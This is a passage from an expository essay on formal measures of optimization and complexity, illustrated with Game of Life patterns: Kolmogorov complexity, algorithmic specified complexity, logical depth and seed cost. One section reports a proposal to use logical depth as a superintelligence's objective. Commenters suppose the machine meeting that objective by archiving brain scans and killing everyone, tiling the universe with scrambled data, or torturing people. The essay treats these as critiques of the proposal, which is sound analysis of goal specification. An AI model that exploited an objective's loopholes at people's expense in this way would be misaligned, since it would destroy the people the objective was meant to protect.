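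The expected length also splits into two terms, H(M₁) + D(M₁‖M₂). The first is the entropy of M₁, or how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second is the KL divergence from the previous section. For the gamble they are 1 bit and 1.64 bits. If the agent can't change the entropy, minimizing the expected length means making the world look as much like M₂ as possible. Wentworth hopes this will give utility functions more meaning than a list of preferences, and it does provide a vivid way to interpret them.

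It also deals with the blank grid, because someone who wants Gemini uses a code that gives Gemini a short name and the blank grid a long one. But the length then measures how well the outcome satisfies the goal, not how hard it was to bring about. The number of bits has no fixed scale, since doubling a doubles every difference in length. The construction also needs a finite Z, which a world with infinitely many states may not have.

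### Difficulty as a long description

The opposite approach treats a long description as a sign that something was hard to make. The best argument for it is the log t bound. A deterministic world adds hardly any information, so most of the information in a complicated target must already have been in the start. A block has little information to supply. Gemini's K is at most about 22 million bits, which is roughly what it takes to list the positions of its live cells.

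This approach fails for random patterns. A square of coin tosses with 5,000 cells on each side has a description length of about 25 million bits, more than Gemini's. By this measure, almost every large pattern would count as hard to make. That is fair only if somebody needs exactly those cells, since otherwise tossing coins is enough to supply the information. K measures how much information is in the finished pattern, whether or not anyone needed it.

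Gregory Chaitin tried to distinguish organization from information by comparing a whole with its parts. A program that computes an entire organism should be shorter than separate programs for its parts combined, if those programs can't refer to one another. The more organized the organism, the faster this gap should widen as the parts get smaller. *Order, Organization, and Randomness* objects that the gap widens fastest for a string of identical digits, so by this measure chicken wire would count as more organized than Gemini.

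Kolmogorov proposed describing only the part of an object that isn't random, an idea Aaronson takes up under the name "sophistication". Instead of x itself, you describe a set S that contains x as a typical member, meaning that once S is available, picking out x must take about log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The sophistication of x is the smallest possible K(S) for such a set. For a random square, S can be the set of all squares of that size, which takes few bits to describe. For a very simple pattern, S can contain that pattern alone. Both score low, as they should. But the log t bound still applies, so any state that a deterministic world reaches from a simple start has a sophistication of at most about log t, however intricate it looks. To avoid this, Aaronson suggests limiting how long the programs may run.

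### Improbability minus description length

Algorithmic specified complexity combines the two quantities by subtracting one from the other. It comes from the debate over intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. William Dembski, a mathematician who supports that view, had argued that "specified complexity" reliably reveals design. As Shallit (2002) summarizes it in a critical review, an event has this property if it matches a pattern that is improbable but that someone with the right background knowledge can describe. Dembski held that neither algorithms nor chance, nor any combination of them, can generate it. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, used conditional description length to turn the idea into a number:

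ASC(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|C).

P is a model of how x might have arisen by chance, and C is the context, or what the describer already knows. A high score requires both improbability and a short description. A random square is improbable but scores about zero because it has no short description, and a block scores low because it isn't very improbable, even though its description is short.

If P is correct, the chance of a score of b bits or more is at most 2^(−b). This is because every x with such a score has P(x) ≤ 2^(−b) · 2^(−K(x|C)), and the terms 2^(−K(x|C)) add up to at most 1. If P describes n flips of a fair coin and there is no context, the score is n − K(x), which is Altair's evidence against the coin.

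Ewert, Dembski and Marks applied the measure to Life in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity in the Game of Life* (2015). The podcast *Intelligent Design the Future* presented the result, in its episode *Algorithmic Specified Complexity Part II*, as a way to measure in bits how far Life patterns are designed. The context is a small language for stating what a pattern does, with five bits for each symbol. The block, for example, is described as the smallest pattern that equals itself after one step. This description takes four symbols, a stop symbol and one bit to ask for the smallest match, for a total of 26 bits. The paper measures a pattern's improbability by counting the bits needed to give its width and height and then either every cell or just the positions of the live ones.

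| Pattern | What the description states | Improbability | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stays the same | 13 | 26 | −13 |
| Blinker | Repeats after two steps | 11 | 40 | −29 |
| Glider | Moves one cell diagonally in four steps | 20 | 52 | −32 |
| Eater | Destroys a glider and recovers | 29 | 134 | −105 |
| Gosper gun | Produces a glider every 30 steps | 196 | 111 | 85 |

The paper's arithmetic has small errors. It prints the block's score as −14, and its formula gives 193 bits for the gun, not 196. More importantly, its descriptions are not always the shortest possible. Any pattern can be quoted cell by cell using 21 extra bits, so no true score is below −21. Describing what the eater does, for example, takes more than four times as many bits as the pattern itself.

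The ranking is still sensible. Soups often produce blocks, blinkers and gliders. The ten most common objects, which make up 99.6% of what soups leave behind, score at most a few bits. Apart from the glider and the lightweight spaceship, the smallest known spaceships for the speeds in the study have large positive scores, and no soup was known to have produced one at the time of the study. The one clear failure is unix, an oscillator that repeats every six steps. It turns up in soups more often than its score implies, though by less than a factor of ten. The study also cites a recipe that builds unix from only six gliders, compared with 28 for the smallest known oscillator of period five and 27 for that of period seven.

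### What the score leaves out

Unix points to a weakness in P. Ewert, Dembski and Marks could not work out how often the running game produces each pattern, so they assumed that the rules make little difference. The log t bound shows how badly this assumption can fail. Their language can express "this small pattern after 1,000 steps" in about 80 bits. Suppose the result is a hundred live cells scattered over a 100-by-100 box. By their method its improbability is about 850 bits, so it scores more than 700, far above the Gosper gun, although nobody designed it. Running a fixed rule can therefore raise the score greatly. Tom English, a critic of the group's work, devoted an article to this "non-conservation".

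The score is evidence only against the chance model used to compute it. A high score might mean that someone designed the pattern or that the model left out a natural process. Devine, in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, finds a related fault in Dembski's earlier decision procedure, which eliminates natural explanations before it considers chance. Devine proposes replacing it with a universal Martin-Löf test, a test for randomness that no practical test can outperform. The argument over conservation was still going in 2019, when The Panda's Thumb's *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* disagreed with Eric Holloway, who maintains that nobody has validly refuted Dembski's claims.

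The choice of context is also arbitrary, and the authors acknowledge that another set of operations would have served as well. A language with a five-bit symbol for the Gosper gun would raise the gun's score by roughly 100 bits, which is more than its current score. The descriptions also depend on the smallest known pattern with a given behaviour being the smallest that exists. If someone finds a smaller one, the old description will refer to that pattern instead, and the old pattern will need a longer description.

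*Order, Organization, and Randomness* makes the more basic objection that a complicated organism needs a long program, just as noise does. Subtracting K therefore removes the organization along with the randomness. Machines in Life that follow instructions provide a test case. If an engineer compresses a machine's instructions as tightly as possible, they look like coin tosses and add almost nothing to the score, even though the machine cannot work without them.

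### Scores for the five patterns

These are rough values in bits. The ASC column uses the method from the 2015 paper, plus a repetition command, which the paper says its language would need for regular arrays.

| Pattern | Description length | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Block | about 13 when quoted | −13 |
| Random 100-by-100 square | about 10,000 | about 0, or slightly below |
| Gemini | at most about 5 million | at least about 16 million |
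| Chicken wire | very short | infinite |
| Still life that no gliders can build | at most about 3,200 | between −21 and about 3,200 |

The figure for Gemini assumes that nearly all its live cells belong to gliders. A list of about 170,000 gliders, with their positions and orientations, is much shorter than a list of every cell. Of the measures in this section, ASC comes closest to the intuitive judgment of the first three patterns, with Gemini far ahead of the other two.

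Chicken wire, a small tile repeated across the plane, shows the problem with rewarding order. It counts as highly optimized if low K indicates optimization, but as trivial if high K indicates difficulty. ASC gives it an infinite score because coin tosses have zero probability of filling the plane with it. Even a large finite patch would score higher than Gemini.

Esolang's *Game of Life* lists an unbuildable still life from 2022 that fits in a box of 60 by 53 cells, so it can be described in at most about 3,200 bits. The smallest still life of this kind, whichever it is, must have a much shorter description, because a short program can go through still lifes in order of size, test whether each contains a patch that all its predecessors must share, and print the first that does. No collision of gliders could produce the still life that this program prints.

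## Logical depth as the measure

The program that searches for an unbuildable still life is short, but it might run for longer than the universe has existed. Bennett's logical depth measures this running time, which description length leaves out. An object's logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible.

Let T(p) be the number of steps for which program p runs. The depth of x at significance level s is

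Dₛ(x) = the smallest T(p) among programs p with U(p) = x and length of p ≤ K(x) + s.

Bennett treats each program that prints x as a hypothesis about how x came about. The shortest program is the most plausible hypothesis, and its running time is the number of steps in that history. A program that is s bits longer than necessary contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. If x has a depth of a trillion steps at 100 bits, anyone who thinks x arose in fewer steps has to accept more than 100 bits of unexplained coincidence. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives a book on number theory as an example of a deep object. Its theorems follow from a few definitions, so it has a short description, but deriving the theorems takes a long time.

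### Why slightly longer programs count

If only the shortest program counted, tiny differences in length could determine a pattern's depth. Let x be the filling of a 20-by-20 box with live and dead cells that leads to the most live cells after 1,000 steps (or the first such filling in a fixed order, if several tie). One program finds x by trying all 2⁴⁰⁰ fillings, and another just lists the 400 cells. Suppose the search program is 380 bits long and the listing program is 420. Judged by the shortest program alone, x would take about 10¹²⁰ trial runs to produce, although a program only a tenth longer prints it at once. On a computer that needed slightly fewer bits to list the cells, the listing program would be the shortest, and x would count as quick to produce.

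The claim is fragile because the depth depends sharply on the significance level. Each extra bit lets the search program specify one more cell directly, which halves the remaining work. At 39 bits, the program still has 2³⁶¹ fillings to try. At 40 bits, a program that lists all 400 cells is short enough to qualify, so the depth falls to the time it takes to print them.

Vitányi proves that allowing a program one extra bit can reduce the logical depth by more than any computable function of the string's length. For strings of n bits, the longest running time of a shortest program outgrows every computable function, since otherwise we could compute K. But once the number of extra bits, s, reaches about n − K(x), the program can contain x literally and print it in about n log n steps (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013, *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*). The whole drop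 therefore happens within about n one-bit increases in s, and at least one of them must account for 1/n of it or more.

Bennett's own definition admits more programs, counting any program for x that can be compressed by fewer than s bits, even if it is much longer than K(x). To see why longer programs count, suppose a program contains 1,000 coin tosses that don't affect its output. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of this program are together as likely as a single program 1,000 bits shorter. An earlier proof of the one-bit result overlooked such programs, and Vitányi corrected it using reversible machines.

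A third version uses probabilities directly. An object is t deep with b bits of confidence if the programs that print it within t steps account for less than 1/2^b of the total probability of all random programs that print it. Antunes and colleagues show that depth in Bennett's compression version implies the same depth in this one with nearly the same confidence, while the reverse implication is looser.

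### Zeros, coin tosses, pi and the halting table

Logical depth is low for both orderly and random patterns. A run of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A run of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest description is roughly the string itself, which takes little time to copy. Alternating zeros with coin tosses also gives a shallow string, since a program can copy the tosses and insert the zeros.

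The second million digits of pi are a candidate for a deeper string. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, points out that the digits of pi look random by any statistical test, although a program for the first N of them needs only about log N bits. A short program can compute two million digits and discard the first half. Nobody has proved that no faster program of similar length exists, so Bennett says only that the string might be deep. Even if it is, it cannot be very deep, because a modern laptop can do the whole calculation in seconds.

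Bennett also constructs a string that is provably deep. For a length N of more than a few thousand bits, a search simulates every program for up to 2^N steps and prints the first N-bit string that these runs produce with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string exists because at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N strings can reach that probability. The search is itself a program of about log₂ N + c bits, where c is a constant, so the string's overall probability is at least about 2^(−log₂ N − c). Dividing one probability by the other gives a depth of 2^N steps with about N/2 − log₂ N − c bits of confidence. The search takes time doubly exponential in N, which is too long to ever run in practice.

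A table of solved halting problems is deeper still. For the first million programs in order of length, the table has a 1 for each one that eventually stops and a 0 for each one that runs forever. The whole table can be reconstructed from a 20-bit number, the count of programs that stop, by running all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped and filling in the remaining entries with zeros. As the table grows, the time this takes grows faster than any computable function. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) uses the fact that the infinite table is "strongly deep". This means that for any computable time limit, the shortest program that produces the table's first entries within the limit is longer than the shortest program without a limit, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed number as more entries are included.

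*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's early description of this kind of object as "superficially random but subtly redundant". Depth requires this redundancy. Chaitin's omega, the probability that a random program halts, contains the same information far more compactly, since its first n bits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. But omega is shallow because its digits are incompressible.

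### The slow growth law

Bennett required that complexity not increase quickly except by an unlikely accident. Depth meets this requirement, and the argument for a deterministic process is short with Bennett's own definition.

1. Let p be a program that prints x in T steps and can be compressed by at most s bits.
2. Let f be a program of c bits that turns x into y in t steps.
3. Running p and then f prints y in about T + t steps.
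4. Suppose someone could compress this joint program by s′ bits. They could recover p by decompressing it and deleting f, which would describe p in about |p| + c − s′ bits, where |p| is its length.
5. But p needs at least |p| − s bits, so s′ is at most s + c, apart from a constant.

So y has a depth of at most about T + t at a significance level only slightly above s + c. If the process also uses coin tosses, their outcomes become part of the program. They rarely make the program much more compressible, because the chance that random bits can be compressed by k bits is at most about 2^(−k).

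In Life, f is a simulator for the rule together with the number of steps to run. Running ten steps adds only a few bits and very little time, so it cannot turn a shallow pattern into a deep one. The law also gives upper bounds on the depth of soups. A computer can choose the starting cells at random and simulate 1,000 steps, so the resulting pattern is unlikely to have a depth much greater than the simulation's running time.

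Two shallow strings can be deep together, which looks like a loophole in the law. If x is a deep string and r is a string of coin tosses of the same length, flipping each bit of r where x has a 1 gives a new string y. Both r and y are as random as coin tosses, so each is shallow, but together they are deep because comparing them reveals x. The law still holds, since y was made from x, which was already deep. But a measure that scores the parts of a machine separately could miss the depth of the whole.

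### How a long history can leave no trace

An object's age may greatly exceed its logical depth. Bennett's example is an old rock whose isotopes record its age, although a computer could simulate its aging quickly. Depth counts only the steps that the object gives evidence for, so an object loses depth when that evidence is erased. If a machine in Life computes for a billion steps and then destroys itself, leaving a single block, that block is as shallow as any other.

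Evidence can also disappear when nothing is erased. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a reversible automaton that starts from a simple pattern. Its early states become steadily deeper, because the best way to account for them is to simulate what happened. That takes about log₂ t bits for the step number t, plus a constant, while quoting a jumbled state of n two-state cells takes about n bits. The true history is therefore the shorter explanation by about

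n − log₂ t bits,

apart from the constant. For 10,000 cells after a million steps, the advantage is nearly 9,980 bits.

Suppose the automaton reaches equilibrium and then keeps running for a random time comparable to its recurrence time, the time it takes to return to its starting state. This can be close to 2ⁿ steps, and a typical number of that size takes about n bits to write down. Specifying the exact step then takes about as many bits as printing the state, so the true history is no longer the best explanation. The state is therefore shallow, even though it took that long to arrive. A step number with a short description, such as 10³⁰⁰⁰, would be an exception, but hardly any numbers of that length have one.

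The opposite error is also possible. An infinite Life grid filled by coin tosses contains a copy of Gemini somewhere at its first step, with no history. A similar accident in physics is a Boltzmann brain, a working brain formed by a chance fluctuation, with memories of events that never took place. A pattern can therefore be evidence of a history only at some level of confidence, which is why depth needs its second parameter.

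### Depth without difficulty, and difficulty without depth

A deep object may serve no purpose. Bennett's provably deep string, for instance, is useful only as an example. One way to address this, adapted from Garrabrant's proposal about disturbance, is to use the smallest depth among all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, rather than the depth of the actual outcome. If all strings are equally good, this minimum is close to zero.

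Cases in which real work leads to a shallow result are harder to fix. Suppose somebody searches for years and finds a 50-bit answer to a difficult problem. Quoting the answer takes 50 bits, while stating the problem may take several hundred, so the near-shortest programs quote the answer, and its depth doesn't reflect the search. This is a serious weakness in Life, where much of the skill lies in finding small patterns that do something unusual. Tightly compressed instructions, which added almost nothing to a machine's ASC, are also a problem for depth, because compression removes the redundancy that would have shown how much computation went into them.

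Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if running it on a computer sets off a long computation. Such an object contains no evidence that anyone has already done the computation, so it may be shallow. A small pattern in Life that keeps changing for thousands of steps is ambitious, but its long future does not make it deep.

An object can also be deep even if it took little effort to make. Bennett once found a beer-can pull-tab outside a conference hotel. A pull-tab is a trivial object, but it is so unlikely to exist without a civilization to make it that it is nearly as deep as the civilization. Asked to compare it with the Alhambra, Bennett said the palace is deeper, "but maybe not much". Depth is therefore a reasonable measure of an object's history but a very poor measure of the work that went into making it.

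Relative depth deals with part of this problem. An object y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. A water bottle on the table is shallow relative to a room that already contains it, and could be deep relative to matter at thermal equilibrium. This matches the intuition of the commenter who wanted the two cases to have different scores. But Bennett deliberately allows any shortcut, "physical or non-physical", in computing a description of the bottle, so depth ignores whether anything in the world could assemble one.

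Depth depends more on the choice of computer than K does. Changing the computer adds at most a constant to K, but it can change running times by a polynomial. In Bennett's example, one machine takes t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, so a depth of a million steps would become about a trillion. It also matters whether the computer is serial or parallel, since a parallel machine can simulate many processes without taking longer. Constants are also a problem for short objects. Bennett thinks objects need to be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust, which rules out the block and most other things soups leave behind.

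An estimate of logical depth can be too high or too low. Finding a faster program of near-minimal length lowers the estimate, while finding a shorter, slower one can raise it. By contrast, any recipe for Gemini gives an upper bound on its glider cost, and a new recipe with fewer gliders lowers that bound. No algorithm can compute the true depth. In *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, Okamoto (2019) argues that depth captures only the computational side of organization. Okamoto wants a computable measure and proposes the size of the smallest circuit of a certain kind that can simulate the process behind an object.

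The measures from the previous section also barely capture depth. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that depth agrees closely with sophistication, but only after each running time is replaced by roughly the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. On that scale, a trillion steps count for at most 40 bits, plus a constant, so sophistication hardly reflects any computation that could happen in practice.

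### Levin's compromise

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ T(p) among programs p with U(p) = x.

One extra bit of program adds as much to Kt(x) as doubling the running time. The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin also devised. In round k, the method runs every program of length l ≤ k for 2^(k−l) steps. Round k takes at most about 2^k steps, because the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs is at most 1. A program p finishes in the first round where k is at least |p| + log₂ T(p), so the search produces x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps.

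Kt is therefore similar to Yudkowsky's optimization power. An outcome of n bits takes about 2ⁿ random draws to find, and an object with a Kt of n takes about 2ⁿ steps to find by trying programs in this systematic way. The systematic search is much more capable. Ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ scored 9,999,999 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. By Kt they score only about 23 bits for the running time, plus the length of a short loop, which is consistent with the reader's view that the task was easy.

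An algorithm can in principle calculate Kt, because the program that quotes x limits the length and running time of the other programs worth checking. But Kt is high for random patterns. A square of 10,000 coin tosses scores slightly more than 10,000 bits. Subtracting K removes most of that score. The difference Kt(x) − K(x) is small for both zeros and coin tosses. For Bennett's provably deep string it is at least about N/2, because every program for that string either is longer than N/2 bits or runs for at least 2^N steps.

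According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, one advantage of depth is that it sets no arbitrary exchange rate between the strength of the evidence and the amount of computation the evidence points to. Kt has the drawback of fixing such a rate, and the rate it fixes penalizes slow programs very little. A trillion steps add only about 40 bits, the same as five bytes of program, so program length dominates almost completely for large objects.

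### Depth as a goal for a superintelligence

Bennett had long linked depth with value. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes the sentence "We propose depth as a formal measure of value." In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), Bennett asked whether the theory of computation could provide a criterion, independent of human interests, for what civilization should preserve.

In 2014 Sebastian Benthall took up the idea in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*. Benthall wanted a goal that would be safe to give to a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at achieving whatever objective it has. The disaster to avoid was an end to human history. If u describes a future state of the universe and h describes humanity when the machine starts, the machine was to maximize

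D(u|h) / D(u),

the depth of the future relative to humanity divided by its depth from scratch.

Commenters suggested alternatives that the machine might prefer to living people. One suggestion was that it could overwrite brains with a fast solver for logic puzzles. Benthall answered that this would raise D(u) as well, and so would not improve the ratio. Another was that it could use people as the moving parts of a giant computer. Benthall replied that the depth of the results would not depend on the parts being human.

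Another commenter compared human history to the key of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. The encrypted message looks random, and therefore shallow, but anyone with the key can recover a deep message. The machine could get a high ratio by encrypting useless computations this way. Benthall thought that human history, being deep, would behave differently from a random key, but conceded that the formula was seriously wrong. It was backwards, because the ratio is close to 1 whenever knowing human history doesn't help compute the future.

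*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* replaces the ratio with a difference:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u|h).

Benthall compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human culture and thought have continued for a few thousand years. In the other, self-replicating machines have covered the planet and destroyed every trace of people. A computer that already has h can compute the first future sooner by starting from h, so g is large. Having h doesn't help it compute the second future, so g is close to zero.

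One commenter objected that the machine could run h through a scrambling function again and again and fill the universe with the output. The output would be much easier to compute with h than without it, but nobody would be alive. Benthall answered that tiling the universe with one scrambled result would limit its depth, and a second commenter replied that the machine could keep scrambling.

A rough inequality Benthall used in the earlier discussion suggests a worse problem. If D(u|h) is at least D(u) − D(h), then g(u) cannot exceed D(h), humanity's depth at the start. A future that contains only an archive of h nearly reaches this maximum, since D(h|h) is close to zero. The machine would have no reason to keep anyone alive once it had made the archive. A commenter on the first post had already asked why it would not scan every brain, store the scans in a secure vault and then kill everybody.

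One commenter asked why the original function would prefer a future in which somebody avoids stubbing a toe, and suggested that the machine might torture people if pain made them think harder. Benthall claimed to address only survival, not wellbeing, and pointed out that humanity continues to exist although people stub their toes all the time. The commenter thought it suspicious that a solution to the large problem could not solve the small one. Another reader objected that the proposal relied mostly on h, since anyone who could describe humanity that completely might as well tell the machine to preserve it. Benthall replied that it is easier to record everything that could matter than to identify what is essential.

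Benthall wanted to protect a process, but logical depth measures a state. Because the measure is based on the fastest plausible route to that state, a record of people can score as high as the people themselves.

### The five patterns

Only the first two depths in this table are reliable. Kt is measured in bits, and the constants that depend on the choice of computer could change the small values considerably.

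| Pattern | Logical depth | Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Block | a few steps | about 20 |
| Random 100-by-100 square | about the time it takes to print | slightly over 10,000 |
| Gemini | a guess: not much more than the time it takes to print | at most about 5 million |
| Chicken wire | infinite for the whole plane, but every finite patch is shallow | infinite for the whole plane |
| Still life that no gliders can build | at most the printing time at high significance, possibly enormous at low significance | at most about 3,200 |

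Gemini's list of gliders expands into the full pattern quickly, so Gemini is shallow unless a much shorter program can produce it. Such a program could exist if Wade or others found parts of the construction recipe by computer search, since it might repeat the search instead of storing the results. Gemini would then be deep at a significance level equal to the number of bits saved, which nobody has worked out.

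No program finishes printing an infinite plane of chicken wire. Bennett's separate definition of depth for infinite sequences avoids this problem by using longer and longer finite pieces. By that definition, chicken wire is as shallow as a run of zeros.

The smallest unbuildable still life might be logically deep, because the only obvious fast program that prints it contains a full copy of the pattern. Its depth depends on how much shorter the slow search program is, and for a pattern this small the difference could be a few bits or none.

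## The smallest seed as the measure

Logical depth does not account for whether anything in a pattern's own world could build it. Seed cost is defined within that world. A seed is a starting pattern that, placed in an otherwise empty grid, evolves into the target, and the target's seed cost is the lowest cost of any such seed.

Let F stand for one step of the world's rule, so that Fᵗ(s) is what the pattern s has become after t steps. Choose a set S of allowed seeds and a price c(s) for each. The seed cost of a target x is then

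C(x) = the smallest c(s) among seeds s in S for which Fᵗ(s) = x at some t ≥ 0.

If no allowed seed ever becomes x, the cost is infinite.

Nobody seems to have developed this into a definition of optimization. The closest thing is a reader's comment on a post about Life. The post, *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, defines two properties of optimizers, which are robustness (reaching a target from many different surroundings) and retargetability (getting a new target through a small change to the system). Both definitions depend on a measure of pattern size, which the post leaves open after listing candidates such as the number of live cells, the bounding box and K. The reader suggested counting the fewest cells you would have to switch on in an empty grid for it to evolve into the pattern, and added that this doesn't work for infinite patterns. This is seed cost with every finite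 pattern allowed as a seed and each live cell counted as 1, though the reader offered it as a measure of size.

### Every pattern is its own seed

The definition allows t = 0, so unless S excludes it, a pattern is its own seed and its cost cannot exceed its price. Requiring at least one step hardly helps, because a still life turns into itself, an oscillator returns to itself, and a spaceship comes from an identical one a few cells away. We could forbid any seed that contains the target, but a copy with one cell missing might still qualify.

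This upper limit doesn't by itself make the measure useless. Description length has one too, since a program can always contain its output verbatim, and K is still informative because many objects have much shorter programs. Similarly, a block has four live cells, but its smallest seed is a three-cell corner that turns into it. No smaller seed works, because with fewer than three live cells nothing is born and everything dies. An orphan has no predecessor, so its smallest seed is the orphan itself. *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (Beer, 2022) catalogues such patterns. If seeds must be finite, chicken wire has infinite cost, because a finite seed has finitely many live cells after any number of steps.

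The ceiling is hard to interpret. If the smallest seed for Gemini were Gemini itself, the measure would reflect only Gemini's size, not the work of building it. This can easily happen. Measured by live cells, the plain recipe for Gemini is larger than Gemini itself. The recipe uses 173,449 gliders, which have 867,245 live cells in total, while Gemini has 846,278.

Seeds should therefore consist of things that are easier to come by than the target. Life enthusiasts settled on gliders from far away. Under the convention LifeWiki describes, the gliders in a synthesis must be able to have come from infinity, meaning that you can trace them all back along their paths without any having to pass through another. This condition prevents someone from packing gliders so tightly that they amount to an arbitrary clump of cells, so a pattern is its own seed only if it is already a set of approaching gliders.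 The smallest seed for the block is now two gliders, since a single glider just flies on. The unbuildable still life has no glider seed, so its measure is now infinite instead of at most 154 live cells.

Gliders are a sensible raw material because they form in soups on their own and travel to where they are needed. The choice is still partly a convention. LifeWiki also allows three somewhat larger spaceships and counts each as three gliders, because gliders can make one at any point along its path.

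### What to charge for

Live cells, unlike bricks or atoms, don't come from a fixed stock that construction uses up, so their number is a poor measure of scarcity. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that Life has no conservation of matter, and that a few live cells can create many more. For example, six gliders can collide to form a breeder, whose population then grows without limit.

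Counting gliders at least counts separate deliveries, but it ignores the distances between the gliders. Those distances can encode any amount of information, which is how fifteen gliders can build anything that gliders can build.

A measure of cost should leave only finitely many seeds below any given amount. Counting live cells or gliders doesn't, because even a handful of either can be spaced out in infinitely many ways. With a measure that does, we can show that some still lifes must have a high cost. A still life never changes, so each seed can end up as at most one still life. If only N seeds cost less than some amount, then at most N still lifes do. For example, suppose a seed's cost is its length in some fixed binary code. Fewer than 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, codewords are shorter than 20 bits. LifeWiki counts 1,646,147 still lifes with 23 cells, so more than a third of them must cost at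 least 20 bits.

| Price | Finitely many seeds below any amount? | Usable for gliders from far away? |
|---|---|---|
| Live cells | No | Yes |
| Number of gliders | No | Yes |
| Area of the bounding box | Yes | No, because the starting distance is arbitrary |
| Bits needed to record the arrangement | Yes | Yes, using each glider's path and timing relative to the others |
| Time | No | Only if the clock starts near the first collision |

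Time is perhaps best treated as a supplement to the seed measure. LifeWiki records a synthesis's construction time, its number of stages and the directions its gliders come from, all separately from the number of gliders. An engineer can usually rearrange a synthesis so that its gliders come from fewer directions, but this tends to require more gliders, more time or more stages. If only one of these quantities is minimized, the others can grow enormously. Following Levin's compromise, we could add log₂ t to the measure, where t is the construction time.

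Suppose we measure a seed s that produces x in t steps by K(s) + K(t), the description length of the seed plus that of the number of steps. By the bound for deterministic worlds, K(x) is at most this sum plus a constant. Since x is its own seed at t = 0, the smallest possible sum is also at most K(x) plus a constant. The measure therefore equals K(x) up to a constant, whatever the world's rule. To get a measure that differs from description length, we have to count something in the world, such as area or the positions of gliders, without letting an outside computer compress the list first.

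### Debris and goals

The definition requires the whole grid to match the target, with nothing left over. Builders in Life often add cleanup steps to a synthesis to remove stray objects. One two-glider collision runs for 530 steps and leaves a beehive, a ship (a six-cell still life), four gliders, eight blinkers and four blocks. If leftovers were allowed, each of these objects would need at most two gliders.

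Free debris also has a much worse consequence. Life contains universal constructors, machines that can build anything gliders can build, given the right instructions. One could in principle design a machine that works through all possible instructions and builds each result in a fresh part of the grid. This single seed would eventually produce every buildable still life, so none of them could have a seed cost above a fixed amount. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, finds that exhaustive search similarly undermines one measure of self-reproduction, and offers a second, based on the length of a proof, whose lower bounds still hold under such a search. For seed cost, the remedy is either to forbid debris or to add the number of bits needed to point out the target in it. For the machine that builds everything, pointing to one product takes about as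 many bits as the instructions for building it.

A softer rule adds a penalty for each wrong cell. In a contest run by the software company LEDAS, each mismatch with the target added 11 penalty points. Leaving the field empty scored 528 points. One entry received 81 points for its starting pattern and ended with 27 mismatches, for a total of 81 + 27 × 11 = 378. This rule gives every target a finite score, even one that can't be built, but the weight of errors relative to the seed is arbitrary.

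Many different grids would satisfy most goals. A builder seldom cares exactly where a block sits, for example. If the target is a set G of grids, its cost is the lowest cost of any member. We can then take Yudkowsky's set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one and find the smallest seed that reaches it. This is the earlier idea of the least disturbance that does as well, now measured in gliders, and effort beyond that minimum no longer counts. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* has an example in which a glider gun, a machine that emits gliders forever, serves the goal of having a glider in a chosen quarter of the grid. A single glider heading that way meets the goal just as well, so the goal's seed cost is one glider.

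When the goal is a set G, it also matters whether the world has to stay in G. In the post, a run "achieves" a goal if it enters the set at some step, and "fixes" the goal if it is in the set at every step from some point on. If the target is a still life alone on the grid, achieving it and fixing it are the same. If the target is any grid with a block in a certain place, a run in which the block lasts one step before something hits it achieves the goal without fixing it. A builder would usually want the goal fixed.

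### What the world's own rule contributes

Measures descended from K involve "finding some computer or abstract automaton which will produce the pattern", according to the notes on *Complexity Measures*, and somebody has to choose that computer. Seed cost uses Life itself as the automaton. Life's rule is fixed, so nobody can lower Gemini's seed cost by designing a computer for the purpose, but we still choose the seeds and the cost assigned to each.

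The measure doesn't count what the rule itself produces. Doubrovinski mentions an "infection" automaton in which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is live. A single live cell there grows into a solid patch of any size, so the patch's smallest seed is one cell. This seems right, since a large patch is trivial to make in that world, though it would be hard to make in Life. But it means we can't infer the size of a pattern's smallest seed in one world from its size in another.

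Seed cost also satisfies Bennett's slow growth law in an unusually strong form. If a seed s becomes x after t steps, then after t + 10 steps it becomes whatever x turns into ten steps later. The same seed produces both patterns, so running the rule can never raise the seed cost (if the measure includes log₂ t, it can rise slightly). Algorithmic specified complexity failed this test when it gave a high score to a hundred scattered cells that a small pattern had produced after 1,000 steps. The seed cost of those cells is no higher than that of the small pattern.

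This measure needs no default distribution, but it uses the empty grid as a baseline, and few real projects start from nothing. To distinguish the two water bottle cases, we can let the world contain surroundings e and look for the smallest seed s that yields x when inserted into e. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines the insertion with a mask, a set of cells in which the inserted pattern replaces the surroundings. Enthusiasts already search this way for the last step of a synthesis, in which a few gliders hit an existing object and convert it into the target.

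### The assembly index

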